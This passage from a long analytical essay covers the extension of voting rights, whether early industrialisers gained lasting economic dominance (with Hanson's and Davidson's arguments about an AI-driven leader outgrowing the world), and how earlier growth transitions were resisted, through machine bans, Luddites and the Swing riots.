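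Lizzeri and Persico describe their theory as complementary to explanations based on the threat of revolution. It is probably better at explaining why some rich townspeople supported reform than why Parliament gave the vote to some people and not others. Votes for women would have made favours even less useful to politicians, yet women waited another 86 years.

Politicians also tried to turn reform to their own party's advantage. In 1866 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal bill because it went too far, but in 1867 he passed a more radical one. His party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was coming and wanted to control the details.

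### Soldiers and strikers

Governments also needed ordinary men to fight. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) argue that a conscript army is effective only if its soldiers make an effort, so an elite that depends on one has to offer them something in return. As with concessions made out of fear, soldiers might doubt that the elite would keep its promise after the war, and the vote gave them a way to enforce it.

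Armies grew so large partly because of industrial technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014). They found that railways let states move and supply far more men, while the missiles and precision weapons of the late twentieth century made mass armies less useful. They explain the size of armies but not who could vote.

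Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues directly tested whether conscription led to wider voting rights, using records from many countries. Conscription made a country more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. That makes sense if soldiers gain leverage only when the government needs them to risk their lives. Prussia conscripted men for a century before it became a democracy.

The argument that conscription led to a wider vote fits Britain's 1918 reform well but its earlier reforms poorly. Britain had a volunteer army when it passed the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. The government introduced conscription in 1916, when about 40% of men had no vote, and it would have been hard to keep denying the vote to those who survived the war. Women had done much of the war work at home, but many munitions workers were women under 30, who were still too young to vote under the 1918 reform.

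Workers could also press for the vote by stopping production. In Belgium, a general strike in 1893 pushed parliament into giving all men the vote, though men with property or education got extra votes. Swedish unions went on strike for the vote before the 1909 voting reform. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal made such strikes unusually powerful. Nearly all of a country's energy passed through a limited number of mines, railways and docks, so a fairly small group of workers could shut down much of the economy.

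Boix thinks the spread of the vote also depended on the kind of workers employers needed. Early factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers, who were cheap and easy to find. In American manufacturing, the proportion of skilled workers fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Later industries needed people who could read instructions and repair machines, and wages rose for a much larger part of the population. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from letting everyone vote. This fits the spread of stable democracy in the twentieth century, but it cannot explain why France gave all men the vote in 1848, before these changes.

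### What rulers needed

In most of these accounts, people in power needed something from people without power. Employers needed workers, generals needed soldiers, and town councils needed people to pay for sewers. Fear of revolt is slightly different, because a crowd can do damage whether or not those in power need anything from it. But governments needed soldiers and police to put down revolts, and they could not be sure these men, who were mostly ordinary people themselves, would obey.

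Rulers' need for ordinary people cannot fully explain why they gained the vote. Kings had depended on farmers for food, taxes and soldiers for five thousand years, and few farmers had gained a say in government. Industrialisation probably made it easier for ordinary people to take advantage of being needed. Thousands of them worked in the same factory and lived in the same streets, and newspapers and railways helped them act together across a whole country. A government could not deal with a national strike one place at a time, as landlords had dealt with villages.

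Voting itself also helped people to organise. *Peasants into Citizens* (Degrave, Lopez-Peceno and Rozenas, 2024) studies French local elections between 1830 and 1848, when the share of people allowed to vote varied between communes. Communes where the share was larger later took more interest in public affairs, organised more and opposed autocracy more strongly. An elite that gave a small group the vote to placate it might therefore face stronger demands for further reform.

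Industrial dictatorships show that rulers can need ordinary people without giving them power. The Soviet Union depended on tens of millions of factory workers and soldiers. It gave them schooling, health care and secure jobs, but its elections offered only one candidate. Germany was among the most industrialised countries when Adolf Hitler destroyed its democracy in 1933. China is now the world's largest manufacturer but has never held a competitive national election under Communist rule.

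Some of these governments used material benefits to avoid sharing power, much as Bismarck had. South Korea and Taiwan both feared that communism would spread to their villages, so they redistributed farmland. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this made both societies more equal and delayed democracy for decades. Both became democracies after they had industrialised, and in South Korea mass protests in 1987 forced the change. These cases may be evidence that industrialisation makes democracy likely but slow to arrive, though China and the Soviet Union are harder to explain that way.

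### Belief, imitation and luck

People also gained the vote in places where those in power seem to have had no need to grant it. New Zealand let women vote in 1893, without a major war or a risk of revolution, when its economy depended mainly on farming. Most white men in the United States could vote before the country had much industry. Even Acemoglu and Robinson think that changing values, rather than fear, brought British women the vote.

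Religion may have helped to change those values. In 2012 the sociologist Robert Woodberry reported that former colonies where Protestant missionaries had been more active were more likely to become democracies, perhaps because the missionaries spread printing, schools and voluntary associations. But religious campaigns do not seem to have decided the English election of 1831. Aidt and Franck counted petitions about slavery and Catholic rights from each constituency, and found that they did not predict where the Whigs gained.

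Political change in one country also inspired or frightened people in others. News of the French revolution of July 1830 reached England before the Swing riots peaked, and marchers in Preston carried the French tricolour. Democracy later spread in waves, in 1848, after both world wars and around 1990. Neighbouring countries were not all at the same stage of industrialisation when these waves came, so comparing each country's economy with its voting laws will miss part of the explanation.

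The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further and argues that democracy survived the industrial age largely because of the United States. Hanson quotes him on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In Deudney's account, industrial warfare favoured very large states, and most democracies were small, but the United States happened to have both an elected government and the size of an empire. It helped to save the remaining democracies in the Second World War and protected them afterwards. Without American power, he writes, there would probably have been no democracies left by the end of the twentieth century. Hanson suspects that if the American continents had never existed, traditional empires would have won the great wars and would mostly run the world today.

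Nobody can test this, since it concerns a single course of events. Boix's figures do show that democracy was fragile. After the First World War, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men, but by 1940 only 13 did. Deudney's argument is weaker as an account of how people first gained the vote. Britain, France, Sweden and New Zealand had all extended the vote widely by 1918 in response to their own strikes, riots and campaigns, long before they depended on American protection.

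## Do the first to grow faster outgrow everyone else?

Britain industrialised before any other country, and its share of gross world product tripled between 1700 and 1870. Other countries then copied its machines, and its share fell. Western Europe and the United States as a group kept their gains for much longer, while China and India lost most of their share of the world economy and much of their political independence.

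Researchers draw opposite lessons from this for AI. Hanson expects the leaders of the next growth transition to gain only a moderate advantage. Tom Davidson of the AI research organisation Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country could end up producing nearly everything. They disagree largely about technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from their developers to everyone else.

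### Shares of the world economy

In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) estimated each country's share of world output. The table gives some of his figures as percentages.

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Western Europe, including the UK | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
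| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 21.4 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| India | 24.4 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Japan | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The figures before 1820 are partly guesswork. Between 1820 and 1913, China's share of world output fell from a third to less than a tenth, although its output was slightly higher in 1913 than in 1820. India's share halved over the same period even though its output rose by 83%. Growth elsewhere therefore accounts for most of the loss. A civil war in China between 1850 and 1864 killed tens of millions of people, which helps explain why the country's output fell between 1820 and 1870.

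The change was even larger in manufacturing. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that China and India together made 57% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and only 5% in 1913. Britain's share rose from 2% to 23% by 1880, then fell to 14% by 1913. Asian incomes may also have fallen further behind Western Europe's than Maddison estimated. Bairoch thought Asians were about as well off as Western Europeans before industrialisation, whereas Maddison put Western European incomes in 1700 about two-thirds above Chinese ones.

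Income gaps between countries also widened for more than a century. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950.

### Conquest and copying

Europeans also came to rule most of the world's land. The historian Daniel Headrick put the share they occupied or controlled at 35% in 1800, 67% in 1878 and 84% in 1914. These figures include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States.

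Industrialisation cannot explain all of this. Europeans had taken much of the Americas and Siberia before anyone built a steam-powered factory. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. But steamships, railways and fast-firing guns made later conquests much cheaper, and European states divided up nearly all of Africa from about 1880 to 1914.

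Under British rule, India could not set its own economic policy. In 1896 the colonial government charged a 3.5% duty on imported cotton cloth to raise money. It put an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills so that the duty would not help those mills compete with mills in Lancashire. An independent government would have had little reason to tax its own mills for that purpose.

China kept its own government but lost control of important decisions. After Britain defeated it in 1842, China had to open ports to foreign merchants and accept treaties that held its import duties to about 5%. Foreign officials later ran its customs service.

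Japan faced similar demands. American warships arrived in 1853, and treaties signed in 1858 stopped Japan from setting its own tariffs or trying most foreigners in its courts. In 1868 a group of samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class, overthrew the government and began to copy Western technology and institutions. They sent senior ministers abroad to study for nearly two years, hired thousands of foreign engineers and teachers, and built railways and a conscript army. Japan regained the power to try foreigners in 1899 and to set its own tariffs in 1911. By then it had won wars against China and Russia and annexed Korea.

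Japan achieved this with a small economy. According to Maddison, its income per person rose by 88% between 1870 and 1913 but was still only 40% of the Western European average. India, which Britain governed, produced nearly three times as much as Japan in 1913. A country's share of world output was therefore a poor guide to whether it controlled its own decisions.

Japan kept its independence, but many of its incumbents lost their privileges. The new government ended the samurai's hereditary payments in 1876 and crushed a samurai revolt the next year. Copying European industry and military methods also didn't always work. Egypt's ruler Muhammad Ali built factories and a large modern army in the early nineteenth century, but European powers made him shrink the army in 1841, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. Japan was further from Europe and owed less to foreign lenders, so its success may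 be partly due to luck as well as good policy.

### How Britain lost its lead

In Maddison's figures, the average person in the United Kingdom was 25% richer than the average Western European in 1700, 63% richer in 1870 and 5% richer in 2001. The United States had overtaken Britain by about 1900. Broadberry (2022) points out in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British income per person grew by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Britain pulled ahead mainly because it had fewer and milder periods of decline than other countries.

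Britain tried to stop other countries from copying it. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. These laws were hard to enforce. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had managed a cotton mill in England, left for the United States having memorized the designs, and he soon helped build a working mill in Rhode Island.

Other countries also had an economic reason to wait. British machines used a lot of coal to save labour, which made sense in Britain, where coal was cheap and wages were high. Broadberry, drawing on Robert Allen's work, explains that engineers had to improve the machines before they were profitable in countries with more expensive coal and lower wages.

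Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, estimated how much diffusion reduced Britain's lead over France. They used patents from both countries to work out how easily inventors could get the knowledge they needed, then simulated two economies that differed only in that access. If neither country could have used the other's technology, Britain's better access to knowledge would have made it grow about one percentage point a year faster than France during the first two decades. When each could use the other's technology, the gap was only about half a point, and it fell to a tenth of a point after three decades. France gained much more from using British technology than from inventing new things based on British ideas.

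With a growth advantage of half a percentage point a year, Britain would have gained about 16% on France in thirty years. British industry actually grew 0.6 to 1.2 points a year faster than French industry in the early nineteenth century, so Britain must have had other advantages too.

A leader's advantage depends on how long others take to catch up and how much it grows in the meantime. If a follower goes through the same steady growth as the leader after a delay, then

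leader's size / follower's size = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If Western European incomes grew steadily between the years Maddison gives estimates for, they reached Britain's 1870 level in about 1907, a delay of 37 years. British income per person had been doubling about every 55 years, so the formula gives a ratio of 1.6, close to the actual 1.63. If output doubled every year instead, a 37-year delay would make the leader more than 100 billion times as large as the follower. A six-month delay would make it only 1.4 times as large, but if output doubled every month, the same six months would make it 64 times as large.

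### Have first movers gained less each time?

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in relative size or power of those who enter a faster growth mode first. In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson argues that this advantage has shrunk with each transition. He writes that the first multicellular organisms were probably a tiny group whose descendants came to dominate much of life on Earth, and that everyone alive now descends from early humans who at times numbered only a few thousand. When farming spread, he estimated, the invading farmers contributed 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali.

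He thought industrialisation brought an even smaller gain. He estimated that Western Europe had 18% of the world's population in 1500, and he doubted that those people were the ancestors of more than half of humanity today. He concluded that their share of humanity, counting descendants, had grown less than 2.5-fold. But his figures allow growth of up to 2.8-fold, or 3.8-fold with Maddison's lower estimate of 13% for Western Europe's share in 1500.

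Hanson's figure for farming also needs correcting, because farmers replaced foragers far more completely in much of Europe than he thought. The correction helps his argument by making the drop from farming to industry steeper, but it weakens his claim that farmers had already gained much less than earlier first movers.

Descendants are also a poor measure of power, since the British ruled much of India for almost two centuries but left few descendants there. Output is a better measure, and it shows a larger gain from industry. Western Europe and the main settler countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) produced 22% of the world's output in 1700 and 57% in 1950. Farmers still gained more, since they and their descendants came to produce nearly all the world's food. Hanson's pattern therefore seems to hold for the two growth transitions with usable data, but two cases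 are weak evidence of a trend.

*Outside View of Singularity* (2008) applies the pattern to AI and concludes that the next transition should bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world." It suggests three reasons the advantage has shrunk: each doubling time spans fewer human generations, people have become better at sharing information, and economies depend on one another over larger areas.

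### Fewer generations per doubling

A human generation is about 25 years. By Hanson's estimates, the economy took about 9,000 generations to double under foraging and 36 under farming. Under industry, it doubles every 15 years, which is less than one generation.

Suppose a group with a new technique raises 1% more surviving children per generation than everyone else, and keeps this advantage for a tenth of the time the economy takes to double. Under foraging, the advantage lasts about 900 generations, and the group grows more than 7,000-fold relative to everyone else. Under farming, it lasts fewer than four generations, and the gain is under 4%. Under industry, it lasts 18 months, which is too short for the children to grow up.

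This reasoning assumes that a head start lasts a fixed number of doubling times, but the past cases don't fit that. Farming took 2,600 years to spread from the Aegean to Britain, which is nearly three of Hanson's farming doubling times. Western Europe's incomes followed Britain's after about two-thirds of a doubling time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that copying sped up even more than growth did.

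Growth in wealth also depends less on the number of generations than growth in population does, because a firm can reinvest its profits every year.

AI could reverse the trend anyway. If output doubled every two weeks and copying an AI system took an hour, each doubling would span 336 AI generations, far more than the number of human generations per doubling under farming. But each copy needs chips to run on, so the number of working copies could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Hanson accepts that this reason is sensitive to generation length and trusts the other two more.

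### Better sharing of information

People who can learn a better technique from those who already use it may adopt it and survive, as Japan did in response to the West. Otherwise, the technique spreads mainly because its users outnumber and displace everyone else.

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that AI is easier to hide than farming or industry. Anyone can look at a field, or buy a machine and take it apart, but an AI company can keep its system on its own server and let customers see only the answers.

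Davidson notes that rivals can still train their own systems on those answers, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. This made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Theft could also do more damage than it did to British industry. Slater had to rebuild the machines from memory, whereas a stolen AI model would work as soon as the thief had enough chips.

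Secrecy could become easier if AI systems took over the research, because fewer employees would know anything worth leaking. Past cases are therefore weak evidence about how long an AI developer could keep its methods secret.

### Dependence on trade

Hanson thinks that Western Europe industrialised as a unit, because Britain was too small to do it alone. He cites a trade model in *Made in America?* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2008), which represents production, prices and trade in Britain and the rest of the world around 1760 and 1850. *Made in America?* changes the trade barriers in the model and recalculates what people would produce and earn.

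Removing the Americas made little difference, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar, corn and timber elsewhere. Large barriers to all trade mattered much more. According to the passage Hanson quotes in *Britain Was Too Small*, with such barriers British incomes would have risen by 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45%. That would have left people in the 1850s about 28% poorer than they were. Productivity would still have grown, but at 0.22% a year instead of 0.4%.

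Britain also came to depend more on trade as it industrialised. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) found that trade had only a small effect on British living standards in the 1760s but a very large one in the 1850s.

Hanson infers that Britain gained little relative to its neighbours, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. Maddison's figures contradict this for 1700 to 1870, when Britain's output rose 2.5-fold relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe's rose 1.8-fold relative to the rest of the world. The figures fit Hanson's inference better for 1700 to 2001, when Britain's output rose only 25% relative to its neighbours', while the combined output of Western Europe, the United States and the other settler countries rose 2.9-fold relative to everyone else's.

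A leader that needs foreign suppliers and customers usually has to share some of the gains with them, but they may still lose their independence. India was a major market for Lancashire's cloth. Clark and colleagues thought British military power had helped open foreign markets, so Britain got some of its trade by force.

AI developers also depend on other countries. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make chips for American firms. But a leading country with capable enough AI and robots might learn to make both the machines and the chips at home. Its dependence on trade would then fall as it pulled ahead, whereas Britain's rose.

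### How a leader could outgrow the world

Davidson's argument starts from an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work that people do. More output can then pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth keeps getting faster. He represents each country's output with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. This is Roodman's growth equation with B equal to 1, applied to each country separately, so each country's growth rate is k times its current output.

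Suppose one country starts with an output of 100 and another with 50, and k is 0.0003. The larger country initially grows by 3% a year and the smaller by 1.5%.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 10 | 143 | 59 | 71% |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 99% |

Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the larger country would have kept its 67% share. In this example it reaches 99% without taking anything from the smaller one. Like Roodman's curve, the equation soon reaches infinity. Actual growth would slow before then, but the leader could already be far ahead.

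This version leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other 75% would grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He notes that the United States and its main allies already have more than half of world output, but the shares he lists add up to only 50.5%. From there, his equation implies that the bloc's output would have to grow about 400-fold to reach 90% of the world total, while everyone else's grew 45-fold. A country that began with 70% would reach 90% after growing only sixfold, while the others grew by little more than half. A bloc that began with a bare majority would therefore have to grow much more, and during that growth rivals could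 copy it or persuade its members to switch sides.

### Could the United States reach 70%?

Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States above 50% of world output by itself, and he uses Britain as a precedent. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. He calculates that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%.

He multiplies the odds by eight, meaning the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce 8/11 of the total, or 73%. Multiplying the American share of 25% by eight would give 200%, which is impossible. The two methods give nearly the same result for a country as small as Britain in 1500, but very different results for one that already has a quarter of the world economy.

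The result also depends on the starting date. The table uses Maddison's figures and ends in 1870, the year in his data when Britain's share was highest. The last column applies the increase in Britain's odds to the United States.

| Starting year | Britain's share | Increase in share by 1870 | Increase in odds by 1870 | Implied US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 7.9-fold | 8.6-fold | 74% |
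| 1600 | 1.8% | 5.0-fold | 5.4-fold | 64% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.1-fold | 3.3-fold | 53% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 38% |

Davidson's arithmetic is about right starting from 1500, but Britain did not begin to industrialise until more than two centuries later. Starting from 1700, the United States would only just pass 50%. Starting from 1760, closer to the usual date for the beginning of the industrial revolution, the United States would reach only 45%, if we assume steady growth between Maddison's dates. About half of Britain's gain after 1700 came from its population growing faster than the world's, rather than from people becoming richer.

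A large country may also find it harder to gain on the rest of the world. Britain could sell cloth to a world market many times its own size, but a country that produced 70% of the world's output would have relatively few foreign customers.

This does not rule out an American majority, since AI could produce a much larger lead than steam engines did. But Britain's experience only weakly supports a figure of 70%.

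### The cost of going alone

A leader with more than half of world output might still need things that only other countries make. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If output doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months, a small setback compared with the benefit of lasting dominance. It could also become self-sufficient gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

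His example assumes that everyone's output falls by the same proportion. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and its output falls to a third while everyone else's halves, each side is left with 20% of the original total and the leader loses its majority. The leader therefore needs to be able to replace what it buys from others at least as easily as they can replace what they buy from it.

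Davidson thinks diffusion is a stronger objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

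To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson doubts it would block sales to other democracies unless a small group had seized power. He thinks the United States and its allies would more likely extend their existing limits on chip exports and try to outgrow authoritarian countries together.

Members of such a bloc might worry that some of them would be outgrown later. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding agreements might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

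The speed of copying also matters. Followers with good AI might copy new products almost as quickly as the leader designed them. Those without it would study the leader's products at human speed, and their copies could be out of date before they were finished. Davidson expects technology to spread a lot by default but is unsure whether this would stop a determined leader.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models when a lead grows and when it fades. Leaving out some terms, including the limits set by hardware, two of its equations are

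yearly change in technology gap = b × deployment gap − a × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap − d × deployment gap

The technology gap measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. Copying and catching up shrink the two gaps at rates a and d. But better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. If b and c are the strengths of these two effects, the lead grows when b × c is larger than a × d.

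Suppose the two gaps start out equal and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both shrink by 10% a year. If each adds 30%, both grow by 10% a year, even with just as much copying. Substantial diffusion can therefore still fail to close the gaps.

Sytsma found both outcomes in thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. Followers usually did much better if they acted while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it, so the results apply only if both are true.

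### Making a lead permanent

An economic lead might disappear once growth slowed, as Britain's did. Davidson suggests a leader could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have a lead that others could not erase by copying its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space, especially if others saw what it was doing.

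He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to stop it.

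Davidson leaves military power out of his argument, but it affects how much control a larger economy would bring. The American economy is many hundreds of times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate what North Korea does, partly because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A country that had outgrown everyone else might eventually develop a defence against such weapons. Until it did, a nuclear-armed rival with a tiny share of world output could refuse to obey it.

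## Did anyone choose or steer the earlier transitions?

Nobody in Britain decided to have an industrial revolution, even though it gave the country power over much of the world. Nobody had decided on farming either, and the first farmers could not have foreseen where it would lead. By the time machines began to replace craftsmen, people could see part of what was coming, and guilds, kings and rioters tried to stop it but mostly only delayed it. Governments and campaigners had more success in changing who gained from industry.

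### Farming by small steps

Wild wheat and barley scatter their seeds when they ripen. People who cut the stalks with sickles lost many of the loose seeds and brought home a larger share of the seeds from the few plants that held on to them. They sowed some of these seeds, and over many harvests this kind of plant became the main kind in the fields. Archaeologists who study plant remains think this took two or three thousand years in south-west Asia, or roughly 100 generations. People didn't have to intend this change, because it could result from harvesting and sowing for the next year's food.

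Going back to foraging became harder just as slowly. Suppose a village of 100, as many people as the local wild food can feed, grows by 0.1% a year once it starts farming. It gains two or three people in the first generation but has about 270 after a thousand years. That is too many for the wild food to feed, though no generation made a decision that looked irreversible.

Graeber and Wengrow argue that the slow pace was deliberate, and that people in south-west Asia grew crops on the side for some three thousand years because they did not want farming to take over their lives. But these people, like the foragers of the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, could limit only their own farming.

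People also began farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including China, New Guinea and Mexico, in the several thousand years after the last ice age. If everyone in south-west Asia had refused to farm, farming would probably have spread from somewhere else. In 2001 the anthropologists Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming. They thought that once the climate settled, competition between groups made farming compulsory in the long run.

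### Bans on machines

European rulers banned machines long before the industrial revolution. In the early 1550s England's Parliament outlawed the gig mill, which raised the surface of woollen cloth so that workers could trim it smooth. In the 1620s the king's council banned the use of a needle-making machine. Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867) lists several bans on the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once. Cologne banned the loom in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685. A later emperor renewed the ban in 1719, which suggests that some weavers had ignored it.

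Many of these bans protected guilds, the associations of master craftsmen who controlled entry to a trade. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argued in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers had good reason to help guilds, because a king gained little from cheaper ribbons and craftsmen who lost their living might riot. But the historian S. R. Epstein thought guilds mainly resisted labour-saving machines and often welcomed techniques that made skilled work more valuable.

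### Why Parliament sided with inventors

British wool workers asked Parliament in 1776 to suppress the spinning jenny, a machine that let one person spin many threads at once. Parliament refused. Workers then asked Parliament to enforce the old rules on their trade, but it repealed those rules in 1809. In 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship rules of the Statute of Artificers, which had restricted entry to many trades for 250 years.

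Mokyr and Nye (2007), in *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth*, attribute this change to an alliance between large landowners and merchants. Landowners were already profiting from industry and paid little of the cost of a stronger state. Government revenue grew nearly five times as fast as the economy between 1688 and 1800, but land tax revenue stayed roughly flat for most of that period. The extra money came mainly from taxes on goods that ordinary people bought.

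Parliament also had the authority to overrule local interests. It passed about 20 acts a year before the revolution of 1688 and 209 a year between 1760 and 1800. Many of the later acts approved a particular road or canal, or let landowners enclose common land. Mokyr and Nye think ideas mattered too, because politicians who had read Adam Smith were less willing to protect a trade at everyone else's expense.

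Frey puts more weight on rivalry between states, which made falling behind dangerous. A parliamentary committee on the wool trade gave this reason in 1806, warning that Britain was "surrounded by powerful and civilized Nations, who are intent on cultivating their Manufactures". It is hard to say which motive mattered most, since members of Parliament who profited from industry could also appeal to the national interest.

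None of this means that Parliament chose the industrial revolution. Mokyr and Nye say that the landed elite could not have anticipated how completely industry would reverse the relationship between town and country. Even Parliament's deliberate interventions had unintended results. In 1721 it banned most printed cotton cloth to protect wool and silk makers. Many historians think that the restrictions on Indian cottons helped to start the British cotton industry, which later overtook wool.

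### Breaking machines

The Luddites began breaking machines in 1811, two years after Parliament repealed the wool laws. In Yorkshire they attacked gig mills and mechanical shears. In Nottinghamshire they smashed stocking frames, which knitters had used for more than two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings or cut knitters' pay, so they were trying to change how employers used the frames, not to get rid of them.

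The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made frame-breaking punishable by death. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813. Workers could not vote, and the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned trade unions, so they had few legal ways to bargain over machines.

Farm labourers broke more machines in the Swing riots of 1830. Threshing, or beating grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether these machines caused the riots. They identified threshing machines from farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes.

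Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in the half of parishes furthest from manufacturing towns, where labourers had fewer other jobs. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land.

This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. The records also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the records show advertisements for the machines in only 36 of those. So Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines, but before 1830 they had seen no less unrest than others.

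Using only the differences in machine use that came from soil, they estimated that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That is too high to take literally. The average parish had 0.06 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so the estimate implies that machines caused about 30% more riots than took place. But the margin of error is wide, and even at its lower end, machines would account for more than 60% of the riots. So there is good evidence that machines were a major cause, though their exact share is uncertain.

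Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19. Yet the rioters may have achieved more than the Luddites. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged them the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas that had riots. This finding deserves less weight because the published article leaves it out. The riots delayed machine threshing but did not prevent it.

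### Rulers who feared industry

Some rulers had far more power to stop industry than any crowd did. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, ask why a ruler would do so when a richer country pays more tax. Their answer is that growth can also strengthen the people who might replace him. In simplified form, the ruler compares

expected income = chance of keeping power × income while in power

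Suppose a ruler receives 100 a year without industry and 150 with it. The percentages in the table are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power if he blocks industry | Chance if he allows it | Expected income if he blocks it | Expected income if he allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 98% | 95% | 98 | 143 |
| In control but afraid of revolt | 90% | 50% | 90 | 75 |
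| Already facing strong rivals | 40% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Afraid of revolt and of a foreign army | 45% | 50% | 45 | 75 |

Only the ruler in the second row gains by blocking industry. A secure ruler has little to fear from industry, and one with strong rivals is already so insecure that allowing it adds little risk. In the last row, a foreign threat can change a ruler's mind because blocking industry becomes dangerous too.

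Acemoglu and Robinson put Russia and Austria in the second row. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the first one came only after he died in 1835. They report that Tsar Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, held back industry because he feared it would gather discontented workers in cities. They put British landowners, and German landowners after 1850, in the first row because both groups had secure positions in government.

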